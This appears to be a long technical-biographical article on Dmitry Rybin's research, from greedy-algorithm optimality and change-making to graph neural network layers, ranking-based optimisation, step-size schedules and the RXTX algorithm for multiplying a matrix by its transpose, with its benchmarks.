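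The second property, known as the exchange property, is why the greedy algorithm works. Suppose each object has a value, the aim is the highest total, and another set has a higher total than the greedy one. With both sets listed from the most valuable object down, let k be the first position where the other set's object is worth more. The other set's first k objects outnumber the k − 1 that the greedy algorithm had chosen by then, so the algorithm could have added one of them to those k − 1. That object is worth more than the algorithm's kth choice, so the algorithm would have taken it first, which is a contradiction.

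Conversely, if removing objects is always allowed but the exchange property fails, some assignment of values makes the greedy algorithm fail. The two directions together are the Rado–Edmonds theorem, which Ilyev (2009), in *Problems on independence systems solvable by the greedy algorithm*, calls one of the key results of matroid theory. In the toll example, the exchange property fails if customers 1 and 3 no longer conflict with each other but both still conflict with customer 2. The set containing only customer 2 is then smaller than the set of customers 1 and 3, but neither of those two can join it. If going free saves 3 for customer 2 and 2 for each of the others, the greedy carrier picks customer 2 and saves 3, although picking the other two would have saved 4.

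Others have extended the theory beyond matroids. Jack Edmonds introduced polymatroids, in which the objects come in adjustable amounts, and *Matroid reinforcement and sparsification* (2024) presents Kruskal's algorithm as a special case of the greedy algorithm for polymatroids. Bernhard Korte and László Lovász introduced greedoids, a looser structure that also covers Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. The greedy algorithm can fail on greedoids, though, and *New Polyhedral and Algorithmic Results on Greedoids* (2018) gives a small example.

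### Coins and knapsacks

Paying an amount with as few coins as possible is a different kind of problem from those in the Rado–Edmonds theorem, which is about structures in which a greedy algorithm works for all values. Here the coin values are fixed in advance, the same coin can be used repeatedly, and the total has to be exact. The greedy algorithm takes the largest coin that fits, as many times as it fits, then moves on to the next largest.

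With American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, the greedy method always gives the fewest coins. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it fails at 6, giving 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. Real currencies have had the same defect. *Optimality of Greedy Change-Making* (Wagon, 2011) gives the example of the old British coins, worth 1, 2, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 60 halfpennies. For 96 halfpennies, or four shillings, the greedy method gives a half-crown, a shilling and a sixpence (60 + 24 + 12), when two florins (48 + 48) would have been enough.

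A result from the 1970s means that one doesn't have to check every possible amount to know whether the greedy algorithm always works for a currency. *Combinatorics of the change-making problem* (2008) credits it to Magazine, Nemhauser and Trotter and calls it the one-point theorem. Suppose the algorithm always works for a set of coins whose largest is c, and a mint adds a larger coin d. Let m be d/c, rounded up to a whole number. The algorithm still always works if and only if it pays the single amount m × c with at most m coins.

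Any system of two coins, one of them worth 1, passes automatically, so the test of American coins starts from 1 and 5. Adding the 10 gives m = 2, and the greedy algorithm pays 2 × 5 = 10 with one coin. Adding the 25 gives m = 3, and the algorithm pays 3 × 10 = 30 with two coins, 25 + 5. These two checks prove that the greedy algorithm uses the fewest possible coins for every amount. Adding a 4 to the coins 1 and 3 gives m = 2, but the algorithm needs three coins to pay 2 × 3 = 6, so that system fails.

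Adding a larger coin can sometimes make the greedy algorithm work for a coin system where it previously failed. Van Cott and Zhang (2023) point out in *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond* that the algorithm fails at 10 with coins of 1, 2, 5 and 6, but works for all amounts once a 10 is added. No set of larger coins can fix the system of 1, 3 and 4. Van Cott and Zhang also mention an elegant criterion, published in 1994, that turned out to be false.

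Finding the fewest coins that make a given amount in an arbitrary coin system has been known since 1975 to be NP-hard, according to *On a variant of the change-making problem* (Letchford and Cheng, 2024). A fast method for every case would therefore also give fast methods for many other hard problems. Testing whether the greedy algorithm always works for a given system is much easier. David Pearson's algorithm does it in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of denominations.

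Change-making is a special case of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing which objects to pack when each has a value and a weight. In *When the Greedy Solution Solves a Class of Knapsack Problems*, Magazine, Nemhauser and Trotter (1975) had already given necessary and sufficient conditions for a greedy method to be optimal in the unbounded version, where there are unlimited copies of each object. Their method uses as much as possible of the object with the lowest cost per unit, then repeats this with what is left.

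### Rybin's unified approach

In *When greedy gives optimal*, Rybin (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a greedy way of selecting objects to be optimal. Together, these conditions determine exactly when the greedy method works, as the one-point theorem does for a new coin. He writes in the abstract that his approach covers the known results for change-making and the unbounded knapsack problem, and yields new ones for a variety of packing problems. The abstract does not mention matroids. The advance he claims is therefore to bring several separate criteria for packing under one framework, since the coin and knapsack criteria were already decades old.

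The abstract also connects packing with "bidirectional capacity installation problems on networks". In these problems, a planner decides how much capacity to install on the links of a network, and equipment usually comes in fixed sizes, like coins. This is the closest either paper comes to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is instead about routing shipments over links that already exist.

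The journal published the paper online on 25 January 2024. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no preprint of it. Since journals usually take months to review a submission, Rybin presumably had a first version by 2023, about two years into his doctorate. Van Cott and Zhang cite the paper in the revised version of theirs, in a list of five works on aspects of change-making that their paper does not address.

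## Doctoral research in Shenzhen: machine learning and optimisation, 2021 to 2026

Rybin moved to China in 2021 for a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. He told HSE University that he had wanted to study AI in a major city, and that he was the first from HSE to make this move. The Shenzhen university gave him a Presidential PhD Fellowship, according to his homepage. His supervisor was Zhi-Quan (Tom) Luo, a Canadian-Chinese researcher in optimisation and wireless communication. Rybin considers choosing the problem the most important part of a doctorate, and he calls Luo one of the world's leading experts at it.

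He received the degree in the summer of 2026, about a month before the interview. His dissertation is titled "Machine Learning-Based Search Methods for Combinatorial Optimisation", which suggests programs that learn where to look among a huge but finite number of options. The paper on RXTX, his 2025 algorithm for multiplying a matrix by its transpose, fits this title best of his known papers. The three joint papers he wrote before it fit less closely. They deal with neural networks for graphs, optimisation by human rankings and the step sizes of an algorithm, and he is the first author of only one.

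### Neural networks that ignore how a graph is numbered

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by links. A computer needs the nodes numbered, but the numbering is arbitrary. A neural network that predicts whether a molecule is toxic should therefore give the same answer however the molecule's atoms are numbered.

This requirement limits what each layer of the network can do. Suppose every node carries one number, and a linear layer computes a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ with adjustable coefficients. If renumbering the nodes must not change the result, all the coefficients have to be equal, so the layer can compute only a multiple of the sum. If the data consist of a number xᵢⱼ for every ordered pair of nodes, the layer can compute only a combination of two sums, one over the entries xᵢᵢ, which pair a node with itself, and one over all the other entries. Maron and colleagues had classified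 these layers in 2019.

Rybin, Sun and Luo (2023), in *Invariant Layers for Graphs with Nodes of Different Types*, extended the classification to graphs with several kinds of node, such as the carbon and oxygen atoms of a molecule. Renumbering may now exchange only nodes of the same type, which leaves the layers more freedom. With two types, there are six independent layers for pairs instead of two. They add up

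- the entries xᵢᵢ for nodes of type 1
- the entries xᵢᵢ for nodes of type 2
- the entries for pairs of different nodes of type 1
- the entries for pairs of different nodes of type 2
- the entries from type 1 to type 2
- the entries from type 2 to type 1

If xᵢⱼ is 1 when nodes i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, the last two layers count the links between the types. A layer that treats all nodes alike cannot distinguish those links from the others.

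With m types, the number of layers is m² + m for pairs and m³ + 3m² + m for data indexed by three nodes. If all three indices refer to the same node, there are m possible types. If exactly two refer to the same node, which can happen in three ways, there are m² combinations of types for each way. If all three refer to different nodes, there are m³ combinations. For k indices, the number of layers is the coefficient of xᵏ/k! in the power series of e^(m(eˣ − 1)). This formula does not depend on the size of the graph, so a network can use the same trained layers on graphs of any size.

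These layers can be used in combinatorial optimisation. In 2019 Gasse and colleagues represented an optimisation problem as a graph, with one type of node for the unknowns and another for the constraints, and trained a network on such graphs to guide branch and bound. Rybin and colleagues point out that the layers in that network are a special case of theirs.

Their experimental results are mixed. They compared their network with three existing ones on four real datasets, using an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. Their network came first on two datasets, scoring 0.625 against 0.619 and 0.901 against 0.888, but both leads are smaller than the standard deviation of its scores over ten runs. It came second on the other two, once by a clear margin (0.661 against 0.685). On an artificial task about how many links connect a group of nodes to the rest of the graph, it scored 0.947 against 0.935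 for the best competitor. The new layers should capture this kind of quantity, so the result supports the theory, but the advantage is small.

### How many indices a network needs

The second, more mathematical part of the same preprint concerns networks built from such layers. Such a network can approximate every function with the right symmetry, but only if its internal data can have enough indices. With n nodes and k indices, the data has nᵏ entries, and the best general upper bound on the k needed was n(n − 1)/2. Seven nodes would need up to 21 indices, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ entries.

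Rybin and colleagues conjectured that n indices are always enough for functions that respect the symmetries of a graph with n nodes. For seven nodes, this would reduce the number of entries to 823,543. They checked the conjecture for all graphs with up to seven nodes but did not prove it.

They did prove a much smaller bound for images. If a function of a d×d image does not change when the whole image shifts, with pixels that leave one side returning on the opposite side, 2d − 1 indices are enough.

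The smallest case shows the idea. Let a 2×2 image have the pixels a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and replace them with four combinations:

- s = a + b + c + d
- u = a − b + c − d
- v = a + b − c − d
- w = a − b − c + d

A horizontal shift swaps a with b and c with d, which leaves s and v unchanged and reverses the signs of u and w. A vertical shift reverses the signs of v and w. Each shift reverses the signs of two factors of uvw, so the product stays the same under both. None of u, v, w, uv, uw and vw is unchanged by both shifts. A product of four or more factors from u, v and w must repeat one of them, and the square of that factor is itself unchanged. Everything unchanged by the shifts is therefore built from products of at most 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 factors.

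For larger images, a similar change of coordinates turns the question into one about pairs of whole numbers, added with wrap-around at d. The problem is then to find the longest list of such pairs that sums to zero while no shorter part of it does. John Olson showed in 1969 that the maximum length is 2d − 1, which is called the Davenport constant of the group these pairs form. The preprint's definition of the constant is off by one, but its bound is right. Rybin and colleagues believed that nobody had used this connection in machine learning before.

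The bound has little practical use. For 28×28-pixel images, it reduces the number of indices from 306,936 to 55, but data with 55 indices would still have 784⁵⁵ entries, a 160-digit number.

### Optimisation by ranking

Rybin wrote his next paper, *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, with Zhiwei Tang and Tsung-Hui Chang of the same university. It appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. People can often say which of several pictures they prefer but find it hard to give each one a meaningful score, so Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) asked how to minimise a function f using only a judge's rankings of a few candidates.

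The usual way to minimise a function is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which f rises fastest, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a step the opposite way. ZO-RankSGD, the new algorithm, estimates this direction from rankings. At the current point x it does the following:

1. It draws m random vectors ξ₁, …, ξₘ from a normal distribution and forms the candidates x + μξᵢ, where μ is a small number.
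2. The judge picks the best k candidates and puts them in order.
3. For every pair in which the ranking shows candidate i to be better than candidate j, the algorithm computes ξⱼ − ξᵢ, an arrow from the better one to the worse.
4. The average of these arrows is the gradient estimate, g = (1/|E|) Σ (ξⱼ − ξᵢ), where E is the set of ranked pairs and |E| is their number.
5. The algorithm moves to x − ηg, where η is the step size.

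Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² at the point (2, 0), with μ = 0.1, and suppose the random vectors are (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The candidates (1.9, 0), (2, 0.1) and (2.1, 0) have the values 3.61, 4.01 and 4.41, so the judge ranks them in that order. The three arrows are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and their average is (1.33, 0). This average has the same direction as the true gradient, (4, 0), but not the same length, because a ranking contains no information about how much better one candidate is than another. With η = 0.3, the algorithm moves to (1.6, 0), closer to the minimum at (0, 0).

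With real random draws, the estimate is right only on average. The proof uses a lemma that, for a single comparison, the average inner product of the arrow with the gradient is at least the length of the gradient, minus an error proportional to μ. From this, Tang and colleagues derive that, for suitable η and μ, the smallest gradient over T steps has an expected length of order √(d/T), where d is the number of coordinates. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many steps.

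The theorem requires f to be smooth and bounded below, and the judge to make no mistakes. It guarantees only a point where f is nearly flat, which may not be the lowest point. Unlike earlier theoretical work on comparisons, it does not require f to be convex (bowl-shaped). This matters because a function describing human taste is unlikely to be convex.

The analysis also helps in choosing what to ask the judge. In the experiments, a full ranking of 10 candidates worked better than picking the best of 100, even though it yields 45 pairs rather than 99. All 99 pairs contain the same winner, so the noise in the winner's random vector enters every arrow and never averages out. In the bound on the size of the estimate, the factor for such overlaps is 0.99 for the best of 100 and 0.36 for the full ranking of 10.

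On two test functions with 100 coordinates, ZO-RankSGD did about as well as a comparable method that used the actual values. It also beat CMA-ES on those functions and on three simulated robot-control tasks. CMA-ES is a popular method that uses only rankings but often lacks theoretical guarantees.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that turns random noise into a picture matching a description. Small changes to the noise usually give similar pictures, so the method can improve the noise step by step, using human rankings of the pictures directly and leaving the image model unchanged. The usual way of training AI models on human rankings first builds a second model that imitates the judge, then adjusts the original one. In one example, the hands and eyes became more accurate, and in another, orange juice that was in the description but missing from the earlier picture appeared.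 Tang and colleagues ranked the pictures themselves and showed selected examples, so the experiment shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often it does.

### The best steps when there are only a few

Theorists usually study how an algorithm behaves as the number of steps grows without limit, but engineers often have little time to run one. *Finite Horizon Optimization* (Zhang, Rybin and Luo, 2024) studies which step sizes are best when the number of steps, T, is fixed in advance. It cites decoders in mobile networks that may take fewer than 5 steps or at most 15, and planning software for self-driving cars that has to answer within 10 or 20 milliseconds.

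David Young had answered this in 1953 for gradient descent on quadratic functions. Suppose the function's curvature lies between 1 and 9, depending on the direction. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the error (the distance from the minimum) by 1 − ηλ. The best constant step size is 0.2, which multiplies the error by 0.8 in the worst case, or by 0.64 after two steps. Young's rule for two steps (T = 2) gives the sizes 0.128 and 0.460, which together multiply the error by at most 0.47 in every direction.

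The longer step more than triples the error in the steepest direction, so it works only because the other step nearly removes the error there. A rule of this kind therefore guarantees a good result only after exactly T steps. For large T, the number of steps needed grows with √κ instead of κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

Zhang and colleagues carried this idea over to linear programmes, which minimise a linear cost cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. They used the primal-dual method, which keeps a plan x and a list y of prices for violating the constraints, and updates both at each step:

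- x becomes x − η(c + Aᵀy + βAᵀ(Ax − b)), with any negative coordinates set to zero
- y becomes y + η(Ax − b)

The number β sets an extra penalty for violations. Apart from resetting negative coordinates, each step multiplies the combined error in x and y by I − ηM, where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on A and β.

Young's argument about separate directions fails because M is not symmetric. A non-symmetric matrix can stretch vectors even when all its eigenvalues, which describe its long-run growth, are zero. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues but turns (0, 1) into (100, 0). When there are only a few steps, one such stretch can ruin the result.

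Zhang and colleagues found that M breaks up into separate 2×2 blocks. Each block B has the rows (βσ², σ) and (−σ, 0), where σ is one of the singular values of A, the factors by which A stretches certain perpendicular directions. The effect of all T steps on a block is

(I − η₁B)(I − η₂B)…(I − η_T B) = I + a₁B + a₂B² + … + a_T Bᵀ

(in the last term, the exponent T is the number of steps, not a transpose). The step sizes are multiplied together on the left, which makes it hard to search for the best ones directly. On the right, each coefficient a appears only once and to the first power. The problem is convex in these coefficients, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. A standard solver finds the best coefficients in negligible time, since the constraints involve only 4×4 matrices. Factoring the polynomial 1 + a₁x + … + a_T xᵀ then gives the step sizes, which are the inverses of its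 roots.

For the primal-dual method, Zhang and colleagues prove the same improvement from κ to √κ, with κ computed from M. Their proof drops a factor of 2, but this does not affect the rate. The theorem applies only without the condition x ≥ 0, when the problem reduces to solving the equations Ax = b, so it does not cover the linear programmes people need to solve. For those, their argument is heuristic. The rule leaves out resets to zero because they were rare in the tests, affecting at most about 10% of coordinates.

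The evidence for real linear programmes is therefore experimental. On more than 90 problems from Netlib, a standard collection, the method ran on average 3.9 times as fast with the new step sizes as with the best constant step size. This is a large gain for such a small change, but the comparison is with the same simple method, not with the more advanced software that practitioners use. Zhang and colleagues call the paper a preliminary report and leave more advanced versions of the method to later work.

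This is the closest of the three papers to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, because finding the cheapest fractional flow is a linear programme. Rybin had experience with linear programmes by the end of 2024, but the paper is about solving them quickly, while the conjecture concerns what happens when shipments cannot be split.

### The 5G project and a paper on radio beams

Rybin writes on his homepage that during his doctorate he contributed to large projects such as the "optimization of South Korea 5G Network design". He does not name a company, give a date, or describe his role or the result. The claim is plausible because Luo's group worked on wireless networks and had industrial partners, but no other source confirms it.

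*A Linear Time Algorithm for the Optimal Discrete IRS Beamforming* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2022), a wireless paper from the same group, raises a question of authorship. It is about panels that reflect radio signals towards a receiver. Each element of a panel can delay its reflection by one of a fixed set of amounts, and the aim is to choose the delays so that the reflected waves reinforce each other. A panel of 100 elements with four settings each has about 10⁶⁰ combinations.

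The solution represents each reflected wave as an arrow that the panel can rotate by fixed angles, so the received signal is the sum of the arrows. In the best arrangement, every arrow points as closely as possible in the direction of the sum, so knowing that direction would determine all the settings. As the direction moves around a circle, the settings change at no more than N × K points, so the algorithm needs to compare at most 400 candidates in the example. It updates the sum from one candidate to the next instead of recomputing it, which keeps the running time proportional to N on average. Pekcan and Ayanoglu (2023), in *Comments on "A Linear Time Algorithm for the Optimal Discrete IRS Beamforming"*, later corrected the conditions in the paper's main lemma and published a version of the algorithm that performs better.

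An online bibliography's page *Dmitry Rybin* lists the 2022 preprint among his works, but he leaves it off his own list. The version that *IEEE Wireless Communications Letters* accepted on 23 December 2022 lists Shuyi Ren, Kaiming Shen, Xin Li, Xin Chen and Luo as its authors, but not Rybin. Li and Chen worked for Huawei, which also helped fund the research.

A mix-up of names is unlikely, since none of the five names resembles his and the paper comes from his supervisor's group. Ren and colleagues posted five versions of the preprint between November 2022 and September 2023. The most likely explanation is that the first version listed Rybin, a later one omitted him, and the bibliography kept the old entry. He may therefore have contributed to the work, but he is not an author of the published paper.

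## RXTX: a faster way to multiply a matrix by its transpose, May 2025

Rybin introduced RXTX in *XXᵗ Can Be Faster* (2025), written with Luo and Yushun Zhang, who also worked with him on step sizes. The algorithm multiplies a matrix X by its transpose Xᵗ, in which the rows of X become columns. The three report that it uses about 5% fewer multiplications, and about 5% fewer operations in total, than the best earlier method. They posted the paper on 14 May 2025 and revised it two days later, giving "improved presentation" as the only change. The revised version keeps the 5% figures.

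### Where the product occurs and what symmetry saves

If X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then XXᵗ has rows (5, 11) and (11, 25). Each entry is the sum of the products of matching numbers in two rows of X. The 11 is 1×3 + 2×4, and the 5, which uses the first row twice, is 1×1 + 2×2. If each row holds the daily returns of one share, minus their average, XXᵗ contains the covariances of all pairs of shares, up to a constant factor.

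*Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) lists covariance matrices, linear regression and the training of language models among the uses of the product XXᵗ. Muon, a method of updating a model's weights during training, computes XXᵗ repeatedly. *Gram Newton-Schulz* describes a version of that computation that works mostly on XXᵗ rather than X, because XXᵗ is smaller when X has more columns than rows.

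Each entry of XXᵗ is the dot product of two rows of X. The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, so XXᵗ is symmetric. If X is 4×4, at most 10 of the product's 16 entries are different. Each entry takes four multiplications, so the ordinary method needs 40 instead of the 64 required to compute all 16. For large matrices the saving approaches one half.

However, RXTX and every other algorithm for XXᵗ can use its symmetry only to reduce the constant in front of the power of n, not the power itself. Khoruzhii and colleagues prove this in a few steps. For any two square matrices A and B, they form X by stacking A on top of Bᵗ, so that one of the four blocks of XXᵗ is AB. An algorithm that computed XXᵗ with a lower power of n could therefore be used to multiply arbitrary matrices with that lower power too.

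### The older recursion

The method that RXTX improves on takes a few lines to derive. Cook, in *Multiplying a matrix by its transpose*, a blog post from the week after the paper, cuts the matrix into four blocks, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. The blocks of the result are

- AAᵗ + BBᵗ in the top left
- ACᵗ + BDᵗ in the top right
- CCᵗ + DDᵗ in the bottom right

The bottom left block is the transpose of the top right one, so it needs no further multiplication. That leaves six block products. Four of them multiply a block by its own transpose, so they are recursive calls. The other two, ACᵗ and BDᵗ, are general products of unrelated blocks.

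Let S(n) be the number of multiplications this method needs for an n×n matrix, and M(n) the number for a general product. Then

S(n) = 4S(n/2) + 2M(n/2).

Strassen's scheme gives M(n) = 7M(n/2) for the general products, so M(2) = 7, M(4) = 49 and M(8) = 343. Starting from S(1) = 1, the recursion gives S(2) = 6, S(4) = 4×6 + 2×7 = 38, S(8) = 250 and S(16) = 4×250 + 2×343 = 1,686.

For large n, the ratio S(n)/M(n) approaches a constant c. Substituting cM(n) for S(n) and M(n)/7 for M(n/2) turns the recursion into 7c = 4c + 2, so c = 2/3. With the ordinary method, the 7 would be an 8 and c would be 1/2. Symmetry therefore saves a smaller share of the work with Strassen's scheme, which speeds up general products but has no special method for symmetric ones.

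Such a trick exists in some number systems. In *On fast multiplication of a matrix by its transpose* (2020), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic use five block products instead of six, which lowers c to 1/2 even with Strassen's scheme. Their method requires a matrix Y for which YYᵗ is minus the identity. Over the complex numbers, Y can be i times the identity. No real matrix works, because the diagonal entries of YYᵗ would be sums of squares of real numbers, which can't equal −1. The matrices that come from shares, patients and neural networks are real, so for them the constant stayed at 2/3.

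### Eight recursive calls and 26 general products

RXTX cuts X into 16 blocks, X₁ to X₁₆, counted row by row. It computes XXᵗ from 34 block products, 8 of them recursive calls and 26 general products, so its count R(n) satisfies

R(n) = 8R(n/4) + 26M(n/4).

For n = 4, the blocks are single numbers and R(4) = 8 + 26 = 34, compared with 38 for the older recursion and 40 for the ordinary method. For n = 16, R(16) = 8×34 + 26×49 = 1,546, compared with 1,686 for the older recursion. Since M(n/4) is M(n)/49 in the recursion, the limit c of R(n)/M(n) satisfies 49c = 8c + 26, so c = 26/41, or about 0.634. This is 4.9% below the older recursion's limit of 2/3, rounded to 5% in the abstract.

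The saving shrinks as the matrices grow, from 10.5% at n = 4 to 8.3% at n = 16 and 6.3% at n = 64. Two rounds of the older recursion also cut X into 16 blocks and use 16 recursive calls and 22 general products. RXTX uses eight fewer recursive calls and four more general products. When the blocks are single numbers, each call or product takes one multiplication, so RXTX saves four multiplications out of 38. When the blocks are large, a recursive call takes only about two thirds as many multiplications as a general product. Dropping eight calls then saves the equivalent of a little over five general products, and adding four general products reduces the net saving to barely more than one.

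All eight recursive calls go into two corners of the result. The top left block is the sum of X₁X₁ᵗ, X₂X₂ᵗ, X₃X₃ᵗ and X₄X₄ᵗ, and the bottom right block is the same sum for the last row of X. The 26 general products supply everything else, often in surprising ways. The third block on the diagonal should be X₉X₉ᵗ + X₁₀X₁₀ᵗ + X₁₁X₁₁ᵗ + X₁₂X₁₂ᵗ. RXTX builds it from these seven products:

- m₄ = (X₉ − X₆)(X₉ + X₁₃ − X₁₄)ᵗ
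- m₆ = (X₆ + X₁₁)(X₆ + X₇ − X₁₁)ᵗ
- m₇ = X₁₁(X₆ + X₇)ᵗ
- m₉ = X₆(X₆ + X₇ + X₉ − X₁₀ − X₁₁ + X₁₃ − X₁₄)ᵗ
- m₁₇ = X₁₂(X₁₀ − X₁₂)ᵗ
- m₁₈ = X₉(X₁₃ − X₁₄)ᵗ
- m₂₆ = (X₆ + X₁₀ + X₁₂)X₁₀ᵗ

The block equals m₄ − m₆ + m₇ + m₉ − m₁₇ − m₁₈ + m₂₆. Expanding the brackets gives 28 terms, and 24 of them cancel in pairs. For instance, the X₁₂X₁₀ᵗ term from m₂₆ cancels with the one from −m₁₇. The remaining four terms add up to the block.

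This would be a wasteful way to compute the block on its own, since four recursive calls would be enough. It is worthwhile because six of the seven products are also used in other blocks. Five help compute the block for the second and third rows of blocks, and m₁₇ helps compute the one for the third and fourth. The remaining product, m₂₆, is used only for this block.

### How the search found the scheme

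It is hard to imagine anyone finding such a scheme by hand. Rybin, Zhang and Luo used a loop with four steps:

1. A program based on reinforcement learning proposes a large collection of candidate products. Each is a sum of blocks times the transpose of another sum of blocks, and there are far more candidates than the final algorithm can use.
2. A first MILP looks for linear relations, meaning ways to write a target block of XXᵗ as a sum of multiples of candidates.
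3. A second MILP picks the smallest set of candidates that is sufficient for every target.
4. The search goes back to the first step with new proposals.

The loop is a form of large neighbourhood search, a standard technique in combinatorial optimisation that repeatedly frees a large part of the current solution and solves for it again.

The paper illustrates the procedure with a 2×2 matrix. If X has rows (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), there are three targets: x₁x₁ + x₂x₂, x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ and x₃x₃ + x₄x₄. Suppose the candidates include the six obvious products in these formulas and also

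- p = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂)
- q = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)
- r = (x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄)
- s = x₁x₄
- t = x₂x₃

The first MILP then finds two relations for the first target, the obvious one and ½p + ½q, and two for the second, the obvious one and r − s − t. The third target has only its obvious relation. The second MILP compares the combinations. Using r, s and t would bring the total to seven products, while using p and q would replace two products with two others, so the minimum is six. This seems to be the best possible at this size, since Khoruzhii and colleagues also searched the 2×2 case and did not get below six. Savings begin when one product can be used for several targets, which requires larger matrices.

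The first MILP is larger for 4×4 blocks, where there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible terms XᵢXⱼᵗ. A valid relation must give each term the correct coefficient. For the third diagonal block, four coefficients must equal 1 and the other 252 must equal 0. Each of these conditions is a linear equation in the multiples of the candidates, so the task suits a MILP solver.

One can write the second step as a MILP too, with unknowns that are 0 or 1. Let z be 1 for each candidate the algorithm keeps, and y be 1 for each relation it uses. The aim is to minimise the sum of the z's under two kinds of constraint:

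- for every target, the y's of its relations add up to at least 1
- for every relation, y is no larger than the z of each candidate in it

The first kind ensures that the algorithm can compute every block. The second prevents it from using a relation without counting all of that relation's products.

Any relation found in the second step is an exact identity, so bad proposals from the learning program do no harm. But Rybin and his co-authors describe that program only briefly, and it is unclear from the result how much of the success came from learned proposals and whether random ones would have worked as well.

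### The comparison with AlphaTensor

The best-known precedent is AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022. It also uses reinforcement learning to search for matrix algorithms. Each product in such an algorithm multiplies two sums, and a list of coefficients sets how much of the product goes into each entry of the result. AlphaTensor picks the two sums and the coefficients together, one product at a time, until the products' contributions add up to the target. In the search for RXTX, the learning program picks only the two sums, and the MILP solver works out the coefficients.

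Leaving the third ingredient to the solver makes the choice much smaller. Suppose every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. In the 4×4 case, there are then 3¹⁶ possible sums on each side, about 43 million. The third ingredient has one coefficient for each of the 10 distinct entries, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities, and the search would otherwise have to try all of them with every pair of sums. Leaving these coefficients to the solver also means that the search evaluates products as a group. This matters because a product such as m₉ is useful only alongside the products that cancel its unwanted terms.

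AlphaTensor's results are much broader than RXTX, which is a single algorithm for a single kind of product. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AlphaTensor with over 14,000 essentially different ways to multiply 4×4 matrices in 49 multiplications, and with better bounds for more than 70 larger sizes. DeepMind also used it to find algorithms that run fast on particular chips, by making the measured running time part of the reward. AlphaTensor's most famous scheme multiplies 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. RXTX's coefficients are ordinary whole numbers, so it works for the real matrices that occur in applications.

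### From 139 additions to 100

A scheme with fewer products usually needs more additions. RXTX's formulas, as written, take 77 block additions and subtractions to form the factors and 62 to combine the products, 139 in total. Rybin and his co-authors reduced these to 53 and 47, 100 in total, by computing repeated sums only once.

The products above contain two examples. Computing the right-hand factor of m₉ from single blocks takes six additions. But X₉ + X₁₃ − X₁₄ has already been computed for m₄, and X₆ + X₇ − X₁₁ for m₆, so adding those two sums and subtracting X₁₀ takes only two operations. In the output, the third diagonal block includes −m₁₇ − m₁₈ and the block to its right includes m₁₇ + m₁₈, so one addition is enough for both.

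As with Strassen's scheme, the additions hardly matter for large blocks, but they affect the size at which the algorithm becomes worthwhile. With ordinary multiplication, the direct method on 16 blocks uses 16 symmetric products, 24 general ones and 30 additions. If a symmetric product takes half as much work as a general one, these products are equivalent to 32 general ones, compared with 30 for RXTX, which needs 70 more additions. By operation count alone, RXTX is better once the blocks are about 20×20, or X about 80×80.

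### One CPU thread and one graphics card

An algorithm that uses fewer operations doesn't always run faster, so Rybin and his co-authors also timed RXTX on 1,000 samples of 6144×6144 matrices, using a single CPU thread. RXTX took 2.524 seconds on average, 9% less than the 2.778 seconds taken by the standard library routine for the same product. RXTX was faster in 99% of the runs.

The advantage is clearly more than noise, but the saving in arithmetic explains only part of it. If the library multiplies blocks in the ordinary way, one round of RXTX saves 2 parts in 32, or about 6%, and unlimited rounds would save 7%. The rest probably comes from the library. RXTX shifts work from the library's symmetric routine to its general multiplication routine, which may run closer to the processor's top speed because programmers usually put most effort into it. The effect could be stronger, weaker or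 absent on other machines, and the test covered only one.

The evidence for RXTX is less favourable on graphics cards, where most large matrix computations now run. Shitov, in *RTXX CUDA*, wrote an independent version for NVIDIA cards and compared it with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library. In the example run on an 8192×8192 matrix, RXTX took almost twice as long as cuBLAS (146 against 75), but it was faster than an open-source version of the older recursion, which took 185. At about 16,000×16,000, RXTX matched the speed of the symmetric routine in cuBLAS.

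The results from Shitov's program reflect its implementation as well as the algorithm. It repeats several additions to avoid using extra memory, and it hands small blocks to the library instead of using Strassen's scheme, because the available Strassen code made it slower. Someone could no doubt write a better program. Still, NVIDIA's engineers have tuned cuBLAS for years, and the time spent moving 26 sums of blocks in and out of memory can easily cancel out a 5% saving in arithmetic.

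Programmers who need XXᵗ on graphics cards have so far found a simpler saving more useful. *Dion3* (2026) presents routines that compute only the lower triangle of a symmetric product and copy it to the upper one, which avoids about half the operations. On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's two most recent architectures at the time of testing, these routines were much faster than the general one in cuBLAS. RXTX therefore has to beat these routines rather than the general one. Cook reasonably concludes that a 5% saving may be significant in the inner loop of a heavy computation.

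### Rounding errors

The paper does not analyze rounding errors in RXTX, which matter because the algorithm depends on cancellation. The formula for the third diagonal block uses X₆, X₇, X₁₃ and X₁₄, none of which belongs to the third row. Their contributions cancel in exact arithmetic, but leave errors when a computer rounds its results. If the entries of these blocks are much larger than those in the third row, the errors can be larger than the correct answer.

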